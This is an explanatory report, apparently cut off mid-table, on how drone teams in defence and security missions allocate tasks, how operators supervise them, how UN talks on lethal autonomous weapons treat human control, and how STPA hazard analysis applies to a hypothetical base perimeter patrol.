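# Safety and human oversight of drone teams in defence and security missions

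## What a drone team is and how people supervise it

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no one on board, flown by a pilot over radio or by its own software. Drones keep pilots out of danger, but even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist carried by The Straits Times. A drone team is meant to reverse that ratio. Several drones share a mission and coordinate with one another, while one or a few operators give them tasks and supervise them. The commander who authorises the mission may be someone else.

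A swarm is a drone team, often a large one, whose members coordinate mainly by exchanging information among themselves rather than being piloted individually. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Serhii Kupriienko, founder of the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, reserves the word for groups in which every drone has full information about the others and can act without a leader. Other people use it much more loosely, even for light shows, in which every drone flies a script. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, land-warfare researcher Robert Tollast argues that "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" describes today's military systems better than "swarm" does. When the software makes its choices matters more for judging safety than the label does. An engineer can inspect a script before take-off,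 but a team that divides up its own work in flight will do things nobody wrote down in advance, so the engineer has to judge the rules that produce them.

An imaginary patrol guarding a military base can show how the parts of a drone team fit together. All its figures are assumptions. One operator supervises eight camera drones that watch the perimeter and the ground beyond it. Each drone flies at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) and needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention in every 240 seconds, to check its video and battery and perhaps answer a query. Another unit's drones share the airspace but take no orders from this operator. Any use of force against someone the cameras find needs a separate human decision.

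### From an order to a flight path

The operator begins by telling the team what to do, which is hard when one person controls eight aircraft. Jan Carlo Barca of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group sorts the methods into four types in *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026). The operator can pick a ready-made behaviour from a library, such as "patrol this boundary", or change the settings of the software that governs the drones, such as how far apart they fly. The operator can also alter the environment as the drones' software represents it, by placing virtual beacons that attract or repel them, or steer one drone as a leader and let the rest follow.

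Each method has different weaknesses. Picking a behaviour puts little load on the radio network, but the operator depends on the drones to make all lower-level decisions. Changing the settings acts indirectly, through how the drones affect one another, so a small change can have an effect the operator did not foresee. Leading from one drone gives the closest control, but it takes the most work and gives an enemy an obvious target. A ready-made behaviour with a boundary drawn on a map is the natural choice for the base patrol.

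In flight, each drone measures its own position, speed and remaining battery, and recognition software searches its video for people and vehicles. Each drone also sends the others short messages giving its position, where it is heading, its current task and what it has found. Sending more messages does not always help the team. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes drones that at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

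When a sensor on the north-east fence trips, the team must assign one drone to investigate and a neighbouring drone to cover the stretch it leaves, which engineers call task allocation. The next step is route planning, in which the software computes a path to the fence that stays inside the boundary and avoids the other seven drones, as well as the other unit's aircraft if it has any information about them. When the drone's camera detects a figure at the fence, the software shows the image to the operator, who decides whether it is a lost walker, a fox or something that requires calling the guard.

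### Central and distributed coordination

Engineers can put task allocation in one place or spread it across the team. In the central design described in *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the drones report to one server, which plans for the whole fleet. A system now carrying cargo to Ukrainian front-line troops appears to work this way. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that the operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates routes for the entire group so that the drones do not collide.

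With central planning, a computer that holds all the information can in principle find the best plan, and an investigator has one plan to examine afterwards. But according to *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on drone swarms with poor communications, the calculation scales badly as the team grows, and the whole team depends on a single point of failure.

In a distributed design, each drone has its own planner. Two planners with slightly different information may assign their drones to the same task, and the usual remedy is an auction. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning work to drones, explains that a drone gets a task because the score it calculates for that task is competitive, without a dispatcher assigning it. The score can account for travel distance, energy, deadline, risk and the value of the task.

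The standard method is called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which adapts it for scheduling observations, describes its three steps. Each member first builds a bundle, a list of tasks it could take, adding only those on which it can beat the bids it has already received. It then sends out its bids, each containing the bidder's identity, the task's identity and a score. Finally, the members resolve conflicts by having whoever has been outbid drop the task and try for another. The cycle repeats until nothing changes or a time limit is reached.

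Suppose two alarms reach the patrol together, one at the fence and one at the gate, and two drones are free to take one each. Drone 2 scores the fence at 9 and the gate at 6, while drone 5 scores them at 8 and 3. Both bid for the fence. Drone 2 wins, so drone 5 takes the gate, for a total of 12. A central planner would have sent drone 2 to the gate and drone 5 to the fence, for a total of 14. The auction scored lower but needed no central computer. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the known guarantee that, when scores are added up in this way, the result is free of conflicts and worth at least 50% of the best possible total.

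In that guarantee, "free of conflicts" means only that no two drones hold the same task; their flight paths can still cross. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that a task never becomes more attractive to a drone because of the other tasks it already holds. Two alarms on the same stretch of fence break that assumption, since a drone on its way to the first can check the second with little extra flying. The observation-scheduling paper had the same problem with its scores and adjusted them mathematically so that the members would still reach agreement.

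The drones also have to be able to communicate with one another. According to *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025), the algorithm can settle which drone does which task even when the drones have inconsistent information about the situation, but only if the network connects them all. If jamming splits the eight drones into two groups of four, each group can assign a drone to the same alarm, and two drones will set off for it, leaving their own stretches uncovered.

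Many systems fall between the two designs. In one experimental system, built for virtual-reality control, every robot connects to a control centre. Barca classes it as closer to an ordinary multi-robot system than to a true swarm. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a 2026 trial with American and Australian forces in which a British swarm's findings went to a British server, which passed them to the allies' servers. A team can therefore be distributed in the air and still depend on a machine on the ground.

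### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system waits for their approval before it acts, and on the loop when the system acts unless they intervene. (Barca uses the terms a little differently, with "in the loop" covering any active part in low-level decisions.) On the base patrol, the operator is on the loop for spacing, routes and the swap that follows a fence alarm, and can stop the drones at any of these. For the use of force, a person is in the loop and must approve it first.

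So the terms describe a function, not a whole system, and one mission can contain both. According to Auterion (2026), whose software coordinated the drones in the American live-munitions trial of January 2026, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the lethal effects, while the software handled navigation, formation, separation between the drones and final guidance to the target. A buyer learns very little from a brochure that promises "a human in the loop" unless it also names the function. In the Ukrainian attacks that Cherevko describes, a person orders the strike and the drones then determine the exact moment of release. How much that person has decided depends on what can change between the order and the release.

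On-the-loop supervision needs current information and enough time to use it. Barca names delay on the link between operator and swarm as a central difficulty, because it leaves the operator with an outdated idea of what the swarm is doing. Barca also notes that in defence an adversary will often be jamming the radio. On the patrol, a position report that is four seconds old is wrong by up to 60 metres. If the operator takes another six seconds to notice a bad turn and react, the drone has flown 150 metres since it sent the report.

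The division of work can also shift during a mission. Operators may have to move from supervising to making detailed decisions and back again. Barca warns that too little autonomy overloads the operator, while too much leaves the operator underemployed, complacent and slow to understand the situation. Some designs let the operator choose the level of autonomy, which adds to the operator's workload. Others have the software set it, which reduces that workload but means the software helps determine how closely a person supervises it. In mixed designs, the operator and the software share the choice, and the operator can overrule the software.

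### Why eight drones are not one drone eight times over

Drones in a team can cover for one another. If one patrol drone fails, its neighbours spread out and close the gap. But this dependence also means that one drone's mistake can spread to others. The Straits Times describes the Russian V2U attack drone, whose wings come in different colours so that each drone can identify the ones ahead of it in a queue for targets. When a drone sees its predecessor miss, it takes over that target. If it only loses sight of its predecessor, it may jump the queue and cause its followers to do the same. The group can therefore go wrong even when each drone follows its rule correctly, and testing one V2U on its own would not expose the fault.

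Drones that run the same software tend to make the same errors. Suppose the patrol's recognition software misses a crawling person one time in ten. If the misses were independent, two drones watching the same spot would both miss the person only one time in a hundred. But if the cause is a camouflage pattern absent from the training images, the second drone will miss the person whenever the first does, so both will still miss about one time in ten. Part of the British Army's trial was about pooling three allies' images to train recognition software to tell friend from foe. Pooling sensibly saves effort, but it could also give all three allies the same blind spot.

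An operator who checks each of eight drones for 20 seconds spends 160 of every 240 seconds on checks, which leaves 80 spare if no two drones need attention at once. Between checks, a drone can fly 3.6 kilometres. An alarm that takes two minutes to sort out takes up the spare time and another 40 seconds, so two drones miss their turn. An incident at the north-east fence therefore lowers the quality of supervision on the south-west side, where nothing has gone wrong yet. This would not happen if each drone had its own pilot.

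### What is in use, and what is only promised

The best-documented combat use involves small teams. Ukrainian units using Swarmer's software typically fly three drones, one scout and two bombers. The operator sets a search area and orders the attack once the scout has found a target, while the drones plot the route and determine the order of strikes. Cherevko reports that an officer told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that one unit had done this more than 100 times and that others had flown up to eight drones at once. Groups of 25 had flown only in tests. The Straits Times describes a single operator controlling the three drones, while Cherevko counts a crew of three (planner, navigator and operator) in place of the previous nine. Both can be right, since one person may command the drones while the other two do work that isn't counted in the ratio of operators to drones. Comparisons of such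 ratios should therefore account for the rest of the crew.

Company totals are harder to use. Kupriienko told Defense One, in *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), that troops had conducted more than 70,000 operations with Swarmer's software, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor later gave a figure of over 100,000 missions. Neither figure includes how many drones flew each time, so neither shows how often drones worked as a team. Tollast judges in the RUSI commentary that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale. The sources that Ukraine's Arms Monitor compared also disagree, with some describing tests or isolated cases and others regular use. Most likely, some units routinely use very small teams, and large teams are still to come. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist in 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years off, largely because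 the radio networks that link them are hard to scale up.

Carrying cargo may turn out to be the more common use. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in November 2026 that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion had doubled its deliveries within a month with group control. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with a click and pilots them manually, one at a time, only in the last minutes of flight. The announcement gives no figures for losses or collisions.

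The American trial took place at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 8 January. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that troops launched four small drones, some carrying explosives, and that a lead drone guided the other three into a column of inflatable tanks. A defence official confirmed that a single operator had commanded three types of armed drone but did not say whether AI had played a part. In its own account, datelined 13 January, Auterion says three drones hit three targets and calls the event a global first that proved swarm tactics "operational, not theoretical". One demonstration against dummies, with no published count of attempts or misses, is too little evidence for that claim. The trial did show that one soldier can direct three nearly simultaneous strikes on a range. According to Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, the drones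 keep pursuing their assigned tasks if they lose contact with the operator.

Larger numbers come mostly from demonstrations. Janes, the defence publisher, relays Auterion's statements that it flew 20 drones together during a military exercise in Hawaii in November 2025 and 10 in Munich the following month. Barca cites a DARPA programme in which one person deployed 100 robots of mixed types. In a simulated US Army study, 13 soldiers ran a mixed formation of ground and air vehicles for two weeks against a human-controlled opponent. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that the soldiers' self-reported workload held steady as missions grew more complex, but 13 soldiers sharing a formation is very different from one operator with eight drones. The evidence for other claims is weaker still. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated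 one person controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. In May 2026 the Pentagon was planning an autumn demonstration of one operator with a swarm of LUCAS attack drones, as Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* reported.

The Pentagon wants one control system for all of these machines. In January its Defense Innovation Unit opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a mixed fleet (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at the time, wanted it to work through plain language and to give the human a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. In November the Pentagon announced that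 it was moving ahead. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload, and that results will follow when the competition ends. Until then the programme is not evidence of what one operator can safely do.

The later phases of the contest include finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defence officials wanted generative AI, the kind that produces language, to be used only for translating commands. Translation alone can still cause harm. If an operator says "watch the north gate" and the software sends all eight drones there, most of the perimeter is unwatched even though every drone has followed its instructions.

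A new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, may take charge of such systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it on 30 September 2026, and that the Pentagon plans to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise the command before it can be set up as a full unified command.

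## Deciding which choices must stay with people

Before the base buys its eight drones, someone has to decide which choices the software may make and which must wait for a person. The aim is usually called meaningful human control, which means that people should keep enough understanding of a system and influence over it to direct its use of force and answer for it. Having "a human in the loop" does not guarantee this, because that person can approve a strike in two seconds on a blurred picture. Approval in flight is also not always needed, since a person may have settled everything important before take-off.

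### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the best-known account of what such control requires. It sets two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve each action. Both are drawn from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an act when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the place where it operates. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for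 what it does.

A team that divides up its own work can fail the tracking condition without any fault in its software. In the patrol's auction for two alarms, drone 5 ended up at the gate, although drone 2 had scored the gate higher. Suppose the commander is now warned that intruders will come by the gate. If the operator can double the gate's value, drone 2's score for the gate rises to 12, above its 9 for the fence, and drone 5's rises to 6, still below its 8 for the fence. Drone 2 then bids for the gate and drone 5 for the fence, so the better-placed drone goes where the commander is worried. If the software has no setting for the value of a place, the operator can't pass the warning on to the drones, and they divide the work as before.

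An evaluator can test for this by running the same alarms twice, changing only a reason that people care about, and checking whether the drone team behaves differently. The most useful reasons are those the programmers may not have thought of, such as a village fair just beyond the fence. Reasons can also conflict, as when the operator wants a closer look at a parked car but the commander has forbidden flights over that road. The philosophers' condition does not specify whose reasons count for more, so the commander has to rank them in advance and the engineers have to build that ranking into the system.

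Tracing is harder for a team than for a single drone. Drone 5 went to the gate because of two lists of scores, without anyone choosing to send it. The engineer who wrote the scoring rule understands the auction but may never have seen the base, while the operator knows the base but may not know why drone 5 moved. The condition requires at least one person who understands both what the team can do and what that could lead to, so combining the partial understanding of several people does not meet it. On the patrol, this person could be the operator, if they have watched the team allocate tasks badly in training, can see on the screen why a drone got its task, and know before any incident that they are responsible.

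Neither condition has a numerical threshold, and nobody could expect to enforce a contract clause that said "the drones shall track human reasons". Governments have spent years in Geneva trying to agree on something more specific.

### What the United Nations text asks for

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A group of government experts met for 30 days over three years to draft elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, whose remarks to a preparatory meeting are recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach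 agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The quotations below come from an earlier draft, the *Rolling text* of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), dated 18 December 2025. Automatic transcripts of the last week of talks show some of the later changes to the wording. Anyone drafting a contract should work from the adopted report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

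The patrol's drones carry only cameras, but they could still become part of an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS draft covers any "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. A camera drone and another unit's armed drone would fit that description if the camera drone's reports went straight to the armed drone, which then attacked without anyone's approval. The adopted definition also covers several weapons working together, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement.

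According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on the final evening the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair added that people planning an attack have determined a specific group of targets when they pick out a particular formation, but that the system still counts as autonomous when they name only a class of targets and it determines which members to attack. For a drone team, the line would fall between "those four vehicles" and "any vehicle in this area", even if the drones divided up the targets among themselves in both cases.

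**Limits on scale.** The draft asks states to restrict the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a system can carry out autonomously. An engagement is a use of force against a particular target. These limits reduce how much a person has to foresee, and they work best together. A patrol drone can fly nine kilometres in ten minutes, so a time limit without a geographical boundary would restrict very little.

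The type of target matters because some objects change status. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the risk of mistakenly striking a civilian object is much lower.

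The limit on the number of engagements was in dispute until the last week. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the chair to put it back. A drone team needs this limit more than a single weapon does, and it is easy to implement incorrectly. If a commander allows a team of eight armed drones two engagements and each drone keeps its own count, the team can make sixteen. If the drones share one count by radio and jamming splits them into two groups, each group can make two engagements, for a total of four. It is safer to give one engagement each to two named drones before take-off, because the limit then holds without any radio contact.

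Under the December draft, mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including by machine learning during the mission. Some participants in a January consultation objected to the word "significantly" (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). By 3 September the chair had settled on "material" as the clearer term, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the paragraph to still allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised.

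On the patrol, sending one drone to the fence is clearly within those parameters. But suppose four alarms in a row draw four drones to the north-east corner. Each move is routine, but together they turn a perimeter patrol into a search of one corner, which nobody decided to do. The commander should therefore set a parameter for the whole team. For example, no stretch of the perimeter may go unwatched for more than four minutes unless the operator agrees. Software can check this rule continuously, but it cannot check one that depends on the word "significant".

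**Timely deactivation.** The draft asks that people be able to deactivate the system "in a timely manner", or that the system have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. How fast deactivation must be depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A drone flying straight at a boundary 100 metres away will cross it in under seven seconds. If the position report is already four seconds old and the operator takes six seconds to react, the stop comes too late, so the drone needs to check the boundary itself. In a team, the order also has to reach every drone. If one of eight drones is out of radio range, only an onboard mechanism can stop it.

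**Realistic simulation.** States should ensure that people understand systems' capabilities and limits, in part through "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The ICRC, commenting on the July 2026 draft, stressed that test conditions should be variable as well as realistic. In September the chair slightly weakened the duty, from ensuring that people understand the system to ensuring that they can understand it, because understanding is hard to guarantee. The new wording is close to the philosophers' "in a position to understand", but the tracing condition still requires a particular person to be in that position. For the patrol, the operator and commander should take part in the simulations themselves rather than read the engineers' report.

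Software updates can make that understanding outdated. The December draft calls for a new legal review when a modification significantly changes how the system identifies, selects or engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have. A new scoring rule for the auction might not appear to require a review, but it could change which parts of the perimeter the drones watch. Acheson reports that some participants wanted modifications to AI systems to trigger new training as well.

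Under the December draft, states should also "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible" automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The draft does not specify how, though elsewhere it calls for understandable interfaces and training in the system's limits.

### The dispute over human control

Even governments that oppose new rules accept that human control matters. Russia told the preparatory meeting that control is an important part of complying with the law, but said each state should choose its own forms and methods. Much of the argument in Geneva was about what human control consists of.

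For years the drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week the chair proposed "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous control over a weapon in operation, whereas people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission or decide to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls a force may need. On this view, a geofence (a boundary built into the drone's software) is a control measure even when nobody is watching. Portugal held that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control.

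The ICRC's position leaves more room for autonomy than its call for a treaty might suggest. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This is a good standard for a drone team, because pointless approvals do not help to meet it. A commander may meet it without touching the controls by limiting the area, the time and the targets tightly enough to foresee the result. A stop button is not enough if the operator cannot foresee what the drones will attack.

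Singapore's delegate said that air defences may have only seconds to respond, and doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully in that time. Singapore argued that a duty to keep the ability to intervene throughout the operation would be impossible to carry out and would contradict the idea of autonomy. Some weapons do leave very little time; for example, a missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears three kilometres away arrives in ten seconds. But a person walking towards a base fence leaves far more time, so the argument justifies autonomy only for a particular function against a particular threat. A team that needs autonomy against missiles has no reason to extend it to people on foot. Even in air defence, people can still set the limits on area, duration and targets in advance.

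Others argue that autonomy can make war less harmful. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages in this respect, but offered no data. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued the case in more detail over many years. He reasons that a machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot. Testing whether real systems make fewer mistakes than people would require error rates for both when judging the same scenes.

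Even if drones make fewer mistakes than human pilots, a whole team of drones can make the same mistake at once. If eight pilots each misjudge one scene in a hundred, independently, and eight drones with the same software misjudge one in two hundred, always together, each drone is wrong half as often as each pilot, but all eight drones are wrong at the same time.

### Whether the rules should bind

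Countries that want a treaty argue that general law leaves too much open. Existing rules already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions in attack. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that without legal clarity, many national interpretations could undermine these rules. The experts' debate gave some support to that worry. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, while Canada said that the measures were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC regarded them all as a required minimum, with details that vary by case.

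The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would ban these weapons and any others that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in its statement to the expert group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but was willing to leave it for later negotiations. This part of the dispute matters for base security because perimeter patrols mostly look for people.

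Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions, since humanitarian law already applies in full. Reuters reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and sought flexibility on human judgement. Türkiye accepted the experts' report on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard, and opposes using it as a step towards a treaty. These states have a reasonable case, because the most important duties already bind armed forces whatever technology they use, and a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the states with some of the most advanced weapons. But a general duty to take precautions gives engineers very little guidance on what to build, and contractors who are behind schedule will probably skip optional measures.

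The experts' compromise disappointed many supporters of binding rules. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but credits it with affirming that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

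The convention's review conference then met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether to make it a binding protocol, Anews reports. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

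Counts of the treaty's supporters differ because they measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the convention. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries at the November conference supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The ICRC cited 163 states that supported an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. None of these majorities could settle the matter, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and a single objection can block a new measure.

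Drones a base buys now may still be flying when the experts finish their work in 2028. Until then, national rules, including the American and British ones, apply to each country's own forces. Designing for the stricter readings of the UN text from the start would be prudent, since adding a separate human approval to a finished system may mean rebuilding its software and displays and retraining its crew.

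### Who decides what on the base patrol

The table divides the patrol's decisions between people and software. The times are assumptions for the example, and a real base would have to justify its own. "Tracking" here means following someone with a camera, not the philosophers' condition of the same name.

| Function | Who decides | On what information | Within what time | How to reverse the decision |
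|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Each drone's software, inside the search area | Its own position, messages from the other seven drones, any positions the other unit shares | Immediately, without asking | The operator orders the drone to hold or take another route |
| Search area | The commander sets the outer limit; the operator may change the area within it | The base map, nearby homes and roads, the other unit's airspace, stretches left unwatched | Before take-off; in flight, the old area stands until a person changes it | The operator restores the previous area |
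| Identification | The software suggests "person" or "vehicle"; the operator decides who or what it is | Live video, place and time, the guards' known positions | 60 seconds; without an answer, the label stays "unidentified" | The operator corrects the label, and the software notifies everyone who received the old one |
| Tracking | The software may start; the operator must confirm | Live video, the drone's battery, the stretch it has left | 120 seconds; without confirmation, the drone returns to its stretch | The operator breaks off at any time |
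| Passing a target to another unit | The operator, separately for each report | A confirmed identification, the position and its age, any doubts | No deadline, but a report expires 30 seconds after the last sighting | The operator withdraws the report and the other unit acknowledges; impossible once that unit has used force |
| Engagement | A commander with authority to order force | A current view of the person and any bystanders, signs of surrender or injury, a legal assessment | As long as the assessment takes; no answer means no force | The commander cancels before the weapon's release; impossible afterwards |

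The software makes the decisions that people can easily undo. A bad route wastes some battery and a few minutes of coverage, whereas nobody can undo a shooting. The table also specifies what happens when nobody answers a request. An operator busy with another alarm will sometimes miss one, and that must never make a person more likely to be targeted. An unanswered identification therefore stays "unidentified" when the minute is up and does not become "intruder".

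When the patrol passes a target to another unit, it loses control of the consequences. The other unit takes no orders from the operator, and it may treat the patrol's report as more certain than it was. The information also goes out of date quickly. In 30 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 45 metres, and a car travelling at the drones' speed moves 450 metres. The commander who orders force therefore needs a current view and has to make a fresh assessment rather than rely on the operator's approval, which would merge two human decisions into one.

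The operator must have time for all of this. Routine checks leave 80 spare seconds in every 240. If each identification takes 20 seconds, four use up the spare time, and a fifth request will go unanswered or displace a check.

The row on passing a target can become a requirement that an independent tester could check:

*The software shall send a target report to another unit only after the operator has approved that particular report. Before approval, it shall show the operator the live image, the position and the age of the position. It shall block any report based on a sighting more than 30 seconds old. When the operator withdraws a report, the receiving unit's display shall mark it as withdrawn within five seconds; if no acknowledgement arrives in that time, the software shall alert the operator.*

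To test the first sentence, evaluators could run 300 simulated handovers, including cases where two drones report the same person, the radio link fails halfway or the operator does not respond. If the true rate of unapproved reports were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Seeing none would therefore give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, provided the simulated cases resemble real ones. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs with no unapproved reports.

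Those runs test the software, so a team could pass them even if its operator approves everything. The evaluators should include reports that are wrong in ways the operator could detect, such as one in which the software has labelled a guard an intruder, and count how many the operator rejects. The commander should set the pass mark before seeing the results.

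## Finding the ways a drone team can cause harm

The requirement for passing on a target stops the patrol from sending an unapproved report, but it does not stop a mistaken one that the operator approves because the drones all appear to agree. Engineers have to consider more than broken parts to find such problems before the drones fly.

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails and combines the results. For the patrol, this would produce a list of motors, batteries, cameras and radios. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that this approach works only if components behave the same way alone as they do together and do not affect one another through feedback. Drones that bid against each other for tasks and exchange labels do not meet those conditions.

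The handbook gives the example of a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. The handbook also describes a rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them all, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived. Testing one car on dry land would not have revealed this problem.

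The handbook's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Harm occurs when a person or a computer gives a wrong command, fails to give a necessary one, or gives a right one that has no effect. Broken parts are only one of several causes. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. However, Leveson developed the underlying theory, and the handbook gives no data from those comparisons.

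### From losses to a control structure

The analysis starts with losses, meaning outcomes the people involved refuse to accept. For the base, these are the death or injury of any person, an intruder getting in unnoticed, and the destruction of an aircraft. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. The patrol's designers cannot control how quickly a nearby armed unit shoots, but they can control what the patrol reports to it. Three hazards make a reasonable start:

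- **H1:** The patrol reports friendly people or bystanders to another unit as intruders.
- **H2:** A stretch of the perimeter goes unwatched for more than four minutes without the operator's agreement.
- **H3:** A drone leaves its area or comes too close to another aircraft.

"The camera misreads a uniform" is only one possible cause of H1, so it does not belong on this list of hazards. An analyst who starts from the camera may never think of other causes, such as a guard who changed route. Reversing each hazard gives a rule, such as "the patrol must not report friendly people as intruders". A further rule covers what happens if prevention fails, so the operator needs a way to withdraw a report.

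Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls whom. On the patrol, the commander sets limits for the operator, the operator gives tasks and approvals to the team's software, and the software directs the eight drones. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. Messages between drones run sideways, as do reports to the other unit, because neither side commands the other. Beside each person or computer, the analysts write the information needed to give safe commands and where it comes from.

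The drawing alone can expose a flaw. For example, if guards on foot report their positions by radio to a guard post, which occasionally telephones the operator, the drawing has no line from the guard post to the drones' software. The software therefore has no way to receive the positions of the base's own people.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

For each command in the drawing, the analysts work out when it would be hazardous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. That completeness applies to the types of error, and the analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each could occur.

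| Command | Missing | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a target report | An intruder is approaching the guards and nobody warns them | The people in the report are the base's own guards (H1) | The intruder has left and a bystander now stands there (H1) | Does not apply, since approval is a single act |
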